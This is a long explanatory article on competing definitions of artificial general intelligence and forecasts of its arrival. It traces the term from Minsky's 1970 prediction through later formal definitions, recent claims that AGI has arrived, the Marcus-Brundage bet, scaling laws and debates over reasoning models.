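# Is Artificial General Intelligence Years or Decades Away? The Positions and the Evidence

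## What "artificial general intelligence" means and where the idea came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence system with roughly the range of abilities of a human being. The usual contrast is with narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers disagree about how wide AGI's range must be, how well it must perform across that range, and whether it must keep learning after its developers finish building it. People were forecasting such systems decades before they were called AGI. Opinions in 2026 range from "it is here" to "decades away", and some people think the term is too vague for anyone to put a date on it.

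Some of that spread comes from disagreement about what machines can do, and the rest comes from people using different definitions of AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. George Musser replied in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, 2026) that machines met some older definitions several years ago but still lack essential faculties under others. Anyone who says that AGI is years or decades away therefore has to say which definition they are using.

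### Minsky's list

The best-known early forecast appeared in Life magazine in November 1970. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed a ramp across a room, rolled up it and shoved a wooden block off a platform. He also quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, then at MIT. Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. He explained that such a machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, "play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight."

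Minsky's five tasks have very little in common. Reading Shakespeare takes language and some grasp of why people act as they do. Greasing a car takes eyes, hands and a rough idea of where the grease goes. Office politics depends on guessing what colleagues want but don't say. An engineer who built a separate machine for each task could reuse almost nothing from one to the next, yet many ordinary adults can do all five. Generality here means breadth, with one machine managing all five tasks at an ordinary standard. A chess program that already beats every living player would get no closer to that goal by improving at chess.

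Minsky also predicted that the machine, once built, would educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have powers beyond calculation. This second forecast concerns what happens after AGI, and a person can accept either forecast without the other. Darrach checked the timetable with other researchers, who all agreed that the machine would come. Many found the timetable a little wishful, and a common remark was "Give us 15 years," which would have meant 1985.

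The quotation is usually shortened. *This week in The History of AI*, a web column, ends it at "average human being" and so leaves out the list, the only part in which Minsky said what he had in mind. Minsky later disputed the quotation, and histories of the field report that he believed Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach was careless in places. He gives the mathematician Alan Turing the first name Ronald and misspells the name of the robot, Shakey. But his other sources were only some years more cautious than Minsky is in the article. The passage is decent evidence of what AI researchers were willing to tell a reporter in 1970, and weaker evidence of Minsky's own considered estimate.

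### The turn to narrow AI

Darrach's article already showed why the forecast failed, though he did not read it that way. Programs could play board games well but understood little language. One could beat all but a few of the world's best checkers players, and a chess program called Mac Hack could outplay some gifted amateurs. But Shakey understood only about 100 words of written English, and no program could read a book and learn from it. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year attempt to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to get the machine to understand that "Mary had a little lamb" did not mean she ate it.

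Programmers in the 1970s could write out the rules of chess, which are short and make clear who has won. Understanding a nursery rhyme, however, takes thousands of facts about girls, lambs and meals that nobody bothers to write down because every listener already knows them, and programmers could not finish listing them.

By 1982 Minsky had changed his tone and was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. In an essay for AI Magazine (1982), he argued that researchers should first find out how people and computers might use common sense to do ordinary things, and leave works of genius for later. He proposed that a mind consists of many different kinds of parts. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, he recalled that research on common sense continued until the mid-1980s.

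By then funders had lost patience once, and they were about to do so again. People in the field call these slumps "AI winters". Researchers who needed grants or customers moved to problems where they could show success, such as recognising speech, catching card fraud and diagnosing a particular group of diseases from hand-written rules. Narrow AI worked, and it kept getting better. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match.

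### The name

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared the same year in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried about what would happen if two evenly matched powers could fully automate their arms production. Each would be under pressure to start building first, since a rival with even a short head start might win outright. Gubrud needed a term for the software that would run such factories. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could stand in for a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace the people who run mines, fly aircraft or plan battles.

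Hardly anyone noticed, and the name came into general use by another route, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In "2002 or so" (some accounts say 2001), he was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on ways to build powerful AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the other suggestions less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

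The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel had two objections to that term. It made every existing system "weak AI", which seemed rude to the people who had built Deep Blue. Philosophers also used it for a different claim, that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the g factor, the general ability that psychologists think IQ tests measure. Goertzel concedes that this word is imperfect too, because every real system handles some kinds of problem better than others and none will ever be totally general.

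He dates the book to 2005, but Springer's edition carries the year 2007. In it, Goertzel and Pennachin used the term for systems that have some understanding and control of themselves, can solve varied and complex problems in varied settings, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were built. The last condition goes beyond Minsky's list, which covers what a machine can already do. Much of the current disagreement is about this ability to learn.

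Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked in the 1990s about building real thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase". The few who did saw no reason to stop at human-level intelligence, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point" on the way to something greater.

### A formula for generality

If "general" comes in degrees, it ought to be possible to measure it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most ambitious attempt. Legg and Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine learning, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one idea: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned the idea into mathematics:

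Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The letter π stands for the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, such as a program or a person pushing buttons. The letter μ stands for an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward.

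V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment over its whole run. Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total can never exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. The sign Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

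Suppose, as a toy example, that only two environments exist. In the first, an agent earns reward whenever it presses a different button from the one it pressed last. The second is chess. The shortest program for the button task takes 2 bits and the shortest for chess takes 5, though real programs are far longer. The button task then has a weight of 0.25, and chess has a weight of 0.03125. A chess machine scores 0.1 on the buttons and a perfect 1.0 at chess, while a modest all-round learner scores 0.8 on the buttons and 0.2 at chess.

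- Chess machine: 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.03125 × 1.0 = 0.05625
- All-round learner: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.03125 × 0.2 = 0.20625

The learner's intelligence score is almost four times as high. This fits the very low score Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue. They argue that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

The result in the toy case depends on how the environments are weighted. If the two had equal weights, the chess machine would win, with 1.1 against 1.0 before weighting. In the full sum it would also score lower in countless other environments, but the size of each loss would still depend on the weights, which come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter defend this principle with an ordinary intelligence-test question in which people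 must continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10, although a polynomial that also fits the four numbers gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter argue that since people treat 10 as the intelligent answer, a measure of intelligence should on average reward agents that favor simple explanations.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which draws on the study of decisions made with missing data, accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without the razor, the weights need some other justification, and different weights can rank the same agents differently.

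Nobody can compute Υ exactly. Finding K for an environment means finding the shortest program that describes it, which requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. Someone can keep finding shorter programs but cannot, in general, confirm that one is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". Since anyone can only approximate it, they built a prototype test that scores agents on a sample of environments. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for any reasonable language. But a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor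 of about a thousand.

Legg and Hutter's scale is hard to use for dating the arrival of artificial general intelligence because it doesn't mark the human level. The top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that always takes the best possible action and that no computer could run. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would fall. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses, and they suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. Their formula defines what it means for one machine to be more general than another, without assuming that the machine resembles a person, but it can't be used to tell when a machine has become as general as a person.

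### The machines now in question

Later definitions are less pure and easier to apply, and people apply them mostly to large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly. After many repetitions, developers train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, for instance by having a computer check its answers and rewarding the correct ones. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time.

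A model by itself only produces output, so engineers wrap it in a harness, which is software that passes it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. For example, the model writes a command such as "open this file", the harness opens the file and returns the contents, and the model writes the next command. A model that pursues a goal over many such steps, using tools like a browser or a code editor, is called an agent. This meaning is narrower than the one in Legg and Hutter's formula, which also counts a system that guesses coin flips as an agent.

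Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is useful while systems score differently on it. Once the best systems score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and researchers need a harder one. A high score can also mislead, because the model's training text may have included the questions or very similar ones.

Scaling means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters. Developers can scale training, and they can also scale answering by letting a model work on a question for longer before it replies. Scaling is central to the argument about when AGI will arrive because developers can plan and pay for it. If scaling is enough to reach AGI, the date depends largely on money, chips and electricity. Otherwise, it also depends on a new discovery, which can't be scheduled.

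### Four later definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Gubrud's idea of replacement, but applied to the economy rather than the army. The definition refers to something observable, but it leaves a lot open. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages paid, and the charter does not specify whether manual work counts. The value of work also changes as machines take it over, because a job makes up less of the economy once software can do it very cheaply.

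Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI differently, as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He reasons that the human mind is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. By his definition, a system that lacks a single ability, such as long-term planning or real invention, is not AGI, however well it does on everything else. Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, also uses a lower threshold called minimal AGI, which is a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Hassabis and Legg can therefore give different dates for AGI even if they agree about the technology.

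François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at particular tasks is a poor measure of intelligence. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough practice data or built-in knowledge, so its skill is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills, on problems unlike those it has met. By this definition, if two students start with the same knowledge and pass the same exam, the one who needed a week to prepare is more intelligent than the one who needed three years.

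The fourth definition, from *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is a grid that separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. As Musser notes, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The grid has five grades of performance. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means in the top tenth, "Virtuoso" means in the top hundredth, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. Each grade is divided into narrow and general systems, with general systems covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 the researchers placed the leading chatbots in the lowest general grade, "Emerging AGI". Their "Competent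 AGI" is closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI.

We can test one hypothetical system against all four definitions. It is a language model in a good harness, and it does desk work such as bookkeeping, contracts, software, translation and customer complaints. It works alone for days and does better than most people in those jobs. It was trained on more examples than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. It retains nothing from one assignment to the next, so after two years at a firm it has no more knowledge of the place than on its first day. When it learns a board game with newly invented rules, it needs thousands of practice games to reach the level a person reaches in an afternoon. It also fails at any problem that involves picturing a room from another angle.

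Whether this system is AGI by OpenAI's definition depends on whether desk work makes up most valuable work, and so on how one counts the work of nurses, cooks and builders. It clearly fails Hassabis's definition, because people can learn on the job and picture a room, and it cannot. It probably fails Legg's minimal version too, because it cannot pick up a new game as people typically can. It does badly on Chollet's measure despite its skill, because acquiring that skill took so much data. It may well count as Competent AGI on the DeepMind grid, because it matches the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, though someone who gives great weight to learning new skills would rate it lower. It could read Shakespeare and perhaps tell a joke, as Minsky's description requires, but it could not grease a car.

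The definitions describe different abilities, not stricter and looser versions of the same one. A machine with the mind of a bright ten-year-old could learn the new game in an afternoon, remember the next day what went wrong and find its way around an unfamiliar house, but it could not do any of the office system's jobs. It would score far above the office system on Chollet's measure but would not meet OpenAI's definition. The definitions don't determine which of the two machines engineers will build first, so a forecaster can expect the office system within three years and the ten-year-old in thirty without contradiction.

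## The view that AGI is already here, and the view that the term is too vague to date

Some researchers think AGI already exists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the leading chatbots already had the most important parts of AGI, even though they still got simple sums wrong. They compared the chatbots with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slower and less reliable than later computers and had less memory, but its operators could program it with loops and conditions, which its predecessors did not allow. People now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

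Agüera y Arcas and Norvig listed five kinds of breadth in the models of 2023. The models covered any topic that people had written about online, did many tasks, from summarising to customer support, and worked in dozens of languages. Some also handled images and sound. The fifth kind, which they thought especially important, was that users could make up tasks on the spot. One of their examples was asking for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters (such as "give" and "take"). Nobody trains a model to find equiantonyms, so it works from the description in the prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. Unlike a narrow system, a language model will attempt any task a user can describe, including ones its engineers never had in mind.

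Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim covered only information tasks that people can do, that can be set and answered in words, and that can be scored. It also didn't require the work to be very good. They acknowledged that the models made up court cases and were not fit to practise law or medicine, even though they could pass the exams.

Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in September 2026. He argues that a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word well, so a system that masters language also gains a broader ability. Some patients who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but he says that language and reasoning are not clearly separate in the models.

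The essay also complained about critics who keep raising the bar. Some say that a system can only count as AGI if engineers build it a certain way, for instance with explicit logical symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that passing a good test should be enough. Others say that neural networks will never pass the test. The two replied that these critics should wait and see, since newer models kept passing the tests that critics devised. But raising the bar is sometimes reasonable. A person who passes a law exam can usually do a lot of related work that the exam doesn't cover, while a model tuned to the exam may not be able to. If it can't, the exam was a poor measure for machines, and critics have good reason to ask for a harder one. Gary Marcus (2023), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, dismissed the essay in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*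 as one of a long line of breathless predictions going back to Minsky.

### Judging machines as we judge people

Much better models were available by February 2026, when *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* and answered yes. The four scholars work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. As Erika Johnson explains in an account for the University of California, they began with people, who everyone agrees have general intelligence even though nobody knows everything, masters every field or avoids mistakes. They argued that a machine therefore doesn't need perfection or universal mastery to qualify, and that it doesn't have to work like a brain or outdo human beings.

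Chen and colleagues then set out three tiers of evidence. The lowest tier requires only adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the University of California San Diego found that people in a Turing test judged the model GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

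That comparison is weaker than it looks, because we already know a lot about people before we test them. A teenager who wins a mathematics medal can also find her way home, remember last week and learn to use a new phone. Nobody tests her on these things because nearly everyone can do them. A model that wins the same medal may be unable to do one or more of them, so the medal is weaker evidence of its other abilities.

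Several philosophers objected in the comments under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for their profession. Tim Maudlin used an old thought experiment about a giant look-up table that stores a good reply to every possible conversation. Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words and the visible universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But Maudlin's point is that it would converse perfectly without being intelligent at all. He therefore thinks that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that considering it is not prejudice. The example shows that good answers are not the same thing as intelligence, but it is little help in predicting when machines will be able to do certain things, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know.

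Chen and colleagues used the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Critics objected that models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues called the demand for a body anthropocentric and pointed to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story replied that this shifted the argument, because their own definition was already about humans and controlling a body is one of the things human minds do.

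Will Conner thought they dismissed the need for agency too quickly. They had argued that intelligence doesn't require a system to set its own goals, and compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner said it was at least plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations, and that the analogy doesn't refute this.

### Brockman, Huang and the search for a test

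OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the most prominent claim that AGI has arrived when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He told reporters that people might one day look back and date AGI to about this model, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he left readers to decide for themselves but added, "I think we're there."

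He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. There he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened that way. When the interviewer asked whether AGI would need to keep learning after training, Brockman said that as long as a system adapted to its user, he didn't much care whether it did so by changing its parameters or by writing notes to itself.

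Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he credited Astra and promised 400,000 more AI chips. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, covered an earlier announcement in March, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted two before September. In March Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but he did not mention this definition in September. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly does, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false.

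The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, tried to check the claim. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), dated 10 September, found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and found no generally accepted test to use instead. So the society compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers have proposed. Astra has results on some of them, including strong scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The organisation behind the games warns, however, that top marks don't prove AGI. For Turing's imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on other proposed measures.

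The society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. In the same few days, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra helped put it into a form a computer could check. Outside mathematicians still had to examine it. The proof can't show that Astra is general, though it may show how far OpenAI's research has come.

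### The ten-task bet

One test on the society's list is a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. They agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI systems can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. The AGI Society reports that both men regard eight successes as strong evidence of generality.

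Seven of the tasks are things that a capable person or a trained professional might do:

- follow a new film and laugh at the right moments
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without making anything up
- learn a new video game within hours
- write legal briefs that cite only real cases
- turn a plain description into more than 10,000 lines of working code
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

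The other three are to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Brundage can win only if AI manages eight of the tasks. Seven are more ordinary, so at least one must be a prize-level task, which almost no human can do. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, similarly complains that several of Marcus's requirements look more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus and Brundage had said that they drew the list from two of Marcus's essays, which gave criteria for AGI and for intelligence on a par with leading humans. AGI in the ordinary sense could therefore exist even if Brundage loses. And if he wins because several systems managed eight tasks between them, that would not prove that any one of them was general.

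The bet is still open. The only published count of how many of the ten criteria Astra meets seems to be in 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an anonymous summary. It reports Marcus as saying that Astra meets one or two. That is thin evidence, and it is the opinion of one bettor, not the judges. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that was twenty months before Astra.

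### Whether anything is general

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said no definition is stable enough to judge Astra against. OpenAI has described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubts there will ever be a single test, because the word "general" covers too much.

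A more radical objection is that general intelligence does not exist, even in people. Chen and colleagues mentioned this view and set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. Yet Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, had defended it in December 2025. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised. People evolved to be good at getting around the physical world and dealing with one another, but they are poor at chess compared with a computer. He argued that people think their intelligence is general only because they can't imagine the problems that are beyond them.

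Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also pointed out that people had invented chess.

LeCun answered with a calculation about eyesight. If the optic nerve has a million fibres, each either on or off, it can carry 2^1,000,000 patterns. There are then 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting those patterns into two groups, such as "cat" and "not a cat". (With only three fibres, there would be 8 patterns and 256 rules.) LeCun estimated that about 3 × 10^15 bits are enough to describe a brain's wiring, so brains can embody at most 2^(3 × 10^15) rules, a vanishingly small share of the total.

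The arithmetic is sound, but nearly all of those rules are random lists of yes and no that nobody would ever want to learn. Legg and Hutter's formula deals with this by giving complicated environments almost no weight. People are extremely specialised relative to the set of all possible rules, but very general across the problems they care about. LeCun himself said that the dispute was largely about vocabulary. He objects to using "general" for "human-level" but doesn't deny that machines will reach human level one day, so his argument is a reason to change the name but not the predicted date.

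In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that a shared word makes researchers think they agree on a goal when they don't. They also argued that a vague goal encourages bad science, because it is hard to say what would count against a claim, and that a promise of generality lets engineers put off deciding what a system is for. They wanted researchers to set many specific goals and to let more disciplines and communities help choose them. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the term survives partly because the promise of AGI is central to how AI companies pitch themselves to investors.

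### What a definition settles

Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis, who both work for Google, could agree on every one of Astra's test results and still disagree about whether AGI exists, because Agüera y Arcas is asking whether a system is broad and Hassabis is asking whether it lacks any human ability. Once each says which question he is asking, they have nothing left to argue about. The same is true of a dispute over the huge amounts of text that models need. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This is compatible with Chollet's measure, by which the quicker one is more intelligent.

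Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI. Walsh said he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do, a claim that anyone with access to the model can test. Goertzel told Musser that Astra speeds up his work but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less. Whether engineers can build such a system, and how soon, is a factual question, whatever people call the result. Johnson also asked OpenAI why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence, which is a question of values that no experiment can answer.

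The term's vagueness is therefore a poor reason to refuse all dates. Huang's definition from March is crude but checkable. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that this stays hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent alone, does it.

Economists can look for the effects of AGI without defining it. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. As a rule of thumb, he says, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates, so if investors expected growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly, he thinks, because of spending on data centres, but Astra barely moved them. He also cited a paper by Isaiah Andrews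 and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. Investors evidently do not expect an economic explosion soon. They could be wrong, but even if they are right, a fully general machine could exist and change the economy slowly.

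## The case that AGI is a few years away

Several people who build frontier models are bolder than the bond market and expect AGI before 2030. The best known are Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Their argument has four premises:

1. One general way of training neural networks has worked in many unrelated fields.
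2. Results improve predictably as developers add computing power and find better algorithms.
3. Developers can keep doing both for some years.
4. The abilities that models still lack resemble others that they lacked a few years ago and have since gained.

Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the last would expect models to get much better at what they already do but still lack some ordinary human ability.

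### One method for many fields

In 1970 Papert needed a page of instructions to get a computer to handle one line of a nursery rhyme. A large language model needs no such page because it learns everyday facts, such as what people do with lambs, from its training text, along with some contract law, French and chemistry. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) lists biology, physics, mathematics, finance, law and translation among the fields where models have improved greatly in four years. Their abilities now extend a little beyond text. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra first both at building interactive 3D scenes and on an early test of planning and acting in the physical world.

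Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what works), gave a reason to expect this in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over seventy years of AI, he saw that researchers in several fields had built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while and then stopped helping, and simpler programs that used far more computation overtook theirs. In chess, programs designed to capture how masters think lost to programs that searched through huge numbers of moves. In speech recognition, statistical methods trained on recordings beat hand-written rules about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation was that computing keeps getting much cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' insight. He called the lesson bitter because researchers would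 rather have succeeded with their own ideas.

Sutton based the lesson on a handful of cases picked out afterwards, without saying when AGI would arrive or which general method would produce it. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that training on human text is partly another way of putting human knowledge into a machine, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. His essay supports the idea that a general method is a better route to AGI than a detailed theory of the mind, but it is weaker support for the method companies are using now.

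### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, Amodei among them, trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. They used a quantity called the loss. To compute it, they took the probability that a model gave to the fragment that really came next, took the negative logarithm of that probability, and averaged the result over the whole text. A model that always predicted the next fragment with certainty would have a loss of zero. They found that the loss falls along a smooth curve called a power law:

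L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

C is the computing power that goes into training, C₀ is a constant fitted to the data, and α determines how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues found that α is about 0.05 when developers divide the computing power well between a larger network and more text. Ten times as much computing power then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3.0, which means that it typically gives the right fragment a probability of about 5%:

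- 10 times the computing power: loss 2.67, probability about 7%
- 100 times: loss 2.38, probability about 9%
- 1,000 times: loss 2.12, probability about 12%

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power. Later versions of the formula add a constant that more computing power cannot reduce, because even a perfect model could not always predict the next word.

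Developers can fit the curve to small models and use it to predict a large model's loss before paying to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. It added that some abilities remained hard to predict.

Amodei writes that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive abilities as computing power grows, but the laws themselves cover only the loss. Using them to date AGI requires a further step from loss to abilities, which rests on experience. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that scaling laws have predicted improvements very well over a limited range, but that the curves eventually level off and simple laws sometimes break down. They think that if computing power keeps growing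 exponentially, abilities could grow exponentially, linearly, or at some rate in between.

### Longer reasoning, and Toby Ord's objection

In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning models", o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers train such models in an extra stage, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem in mathematics or coding and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps in the successful attempts. These models learn to work through a problem at length before they answer, so a developer can also improve the answers by paying for the model to work longer.

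Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that much of this improvement can happen only once. As 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, explained his argument in early 2026, more than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models seems to have come from giving them longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute per question was affordable, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give every ordinary question ten or a hundred minutes. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human software engineer. Companies also have to pay for thinking time with every question, whereas they pay for training only once.

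Scaling up the training doesn't avoid the problem. A model learning from a book gets feedback on every fragment of text, but one learning by reinforcement may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then find out only whether the final answer was right, not which steps were good or bad. Ord estimates that models may learn about a millionth as much per unit of computing this way as they did from text.

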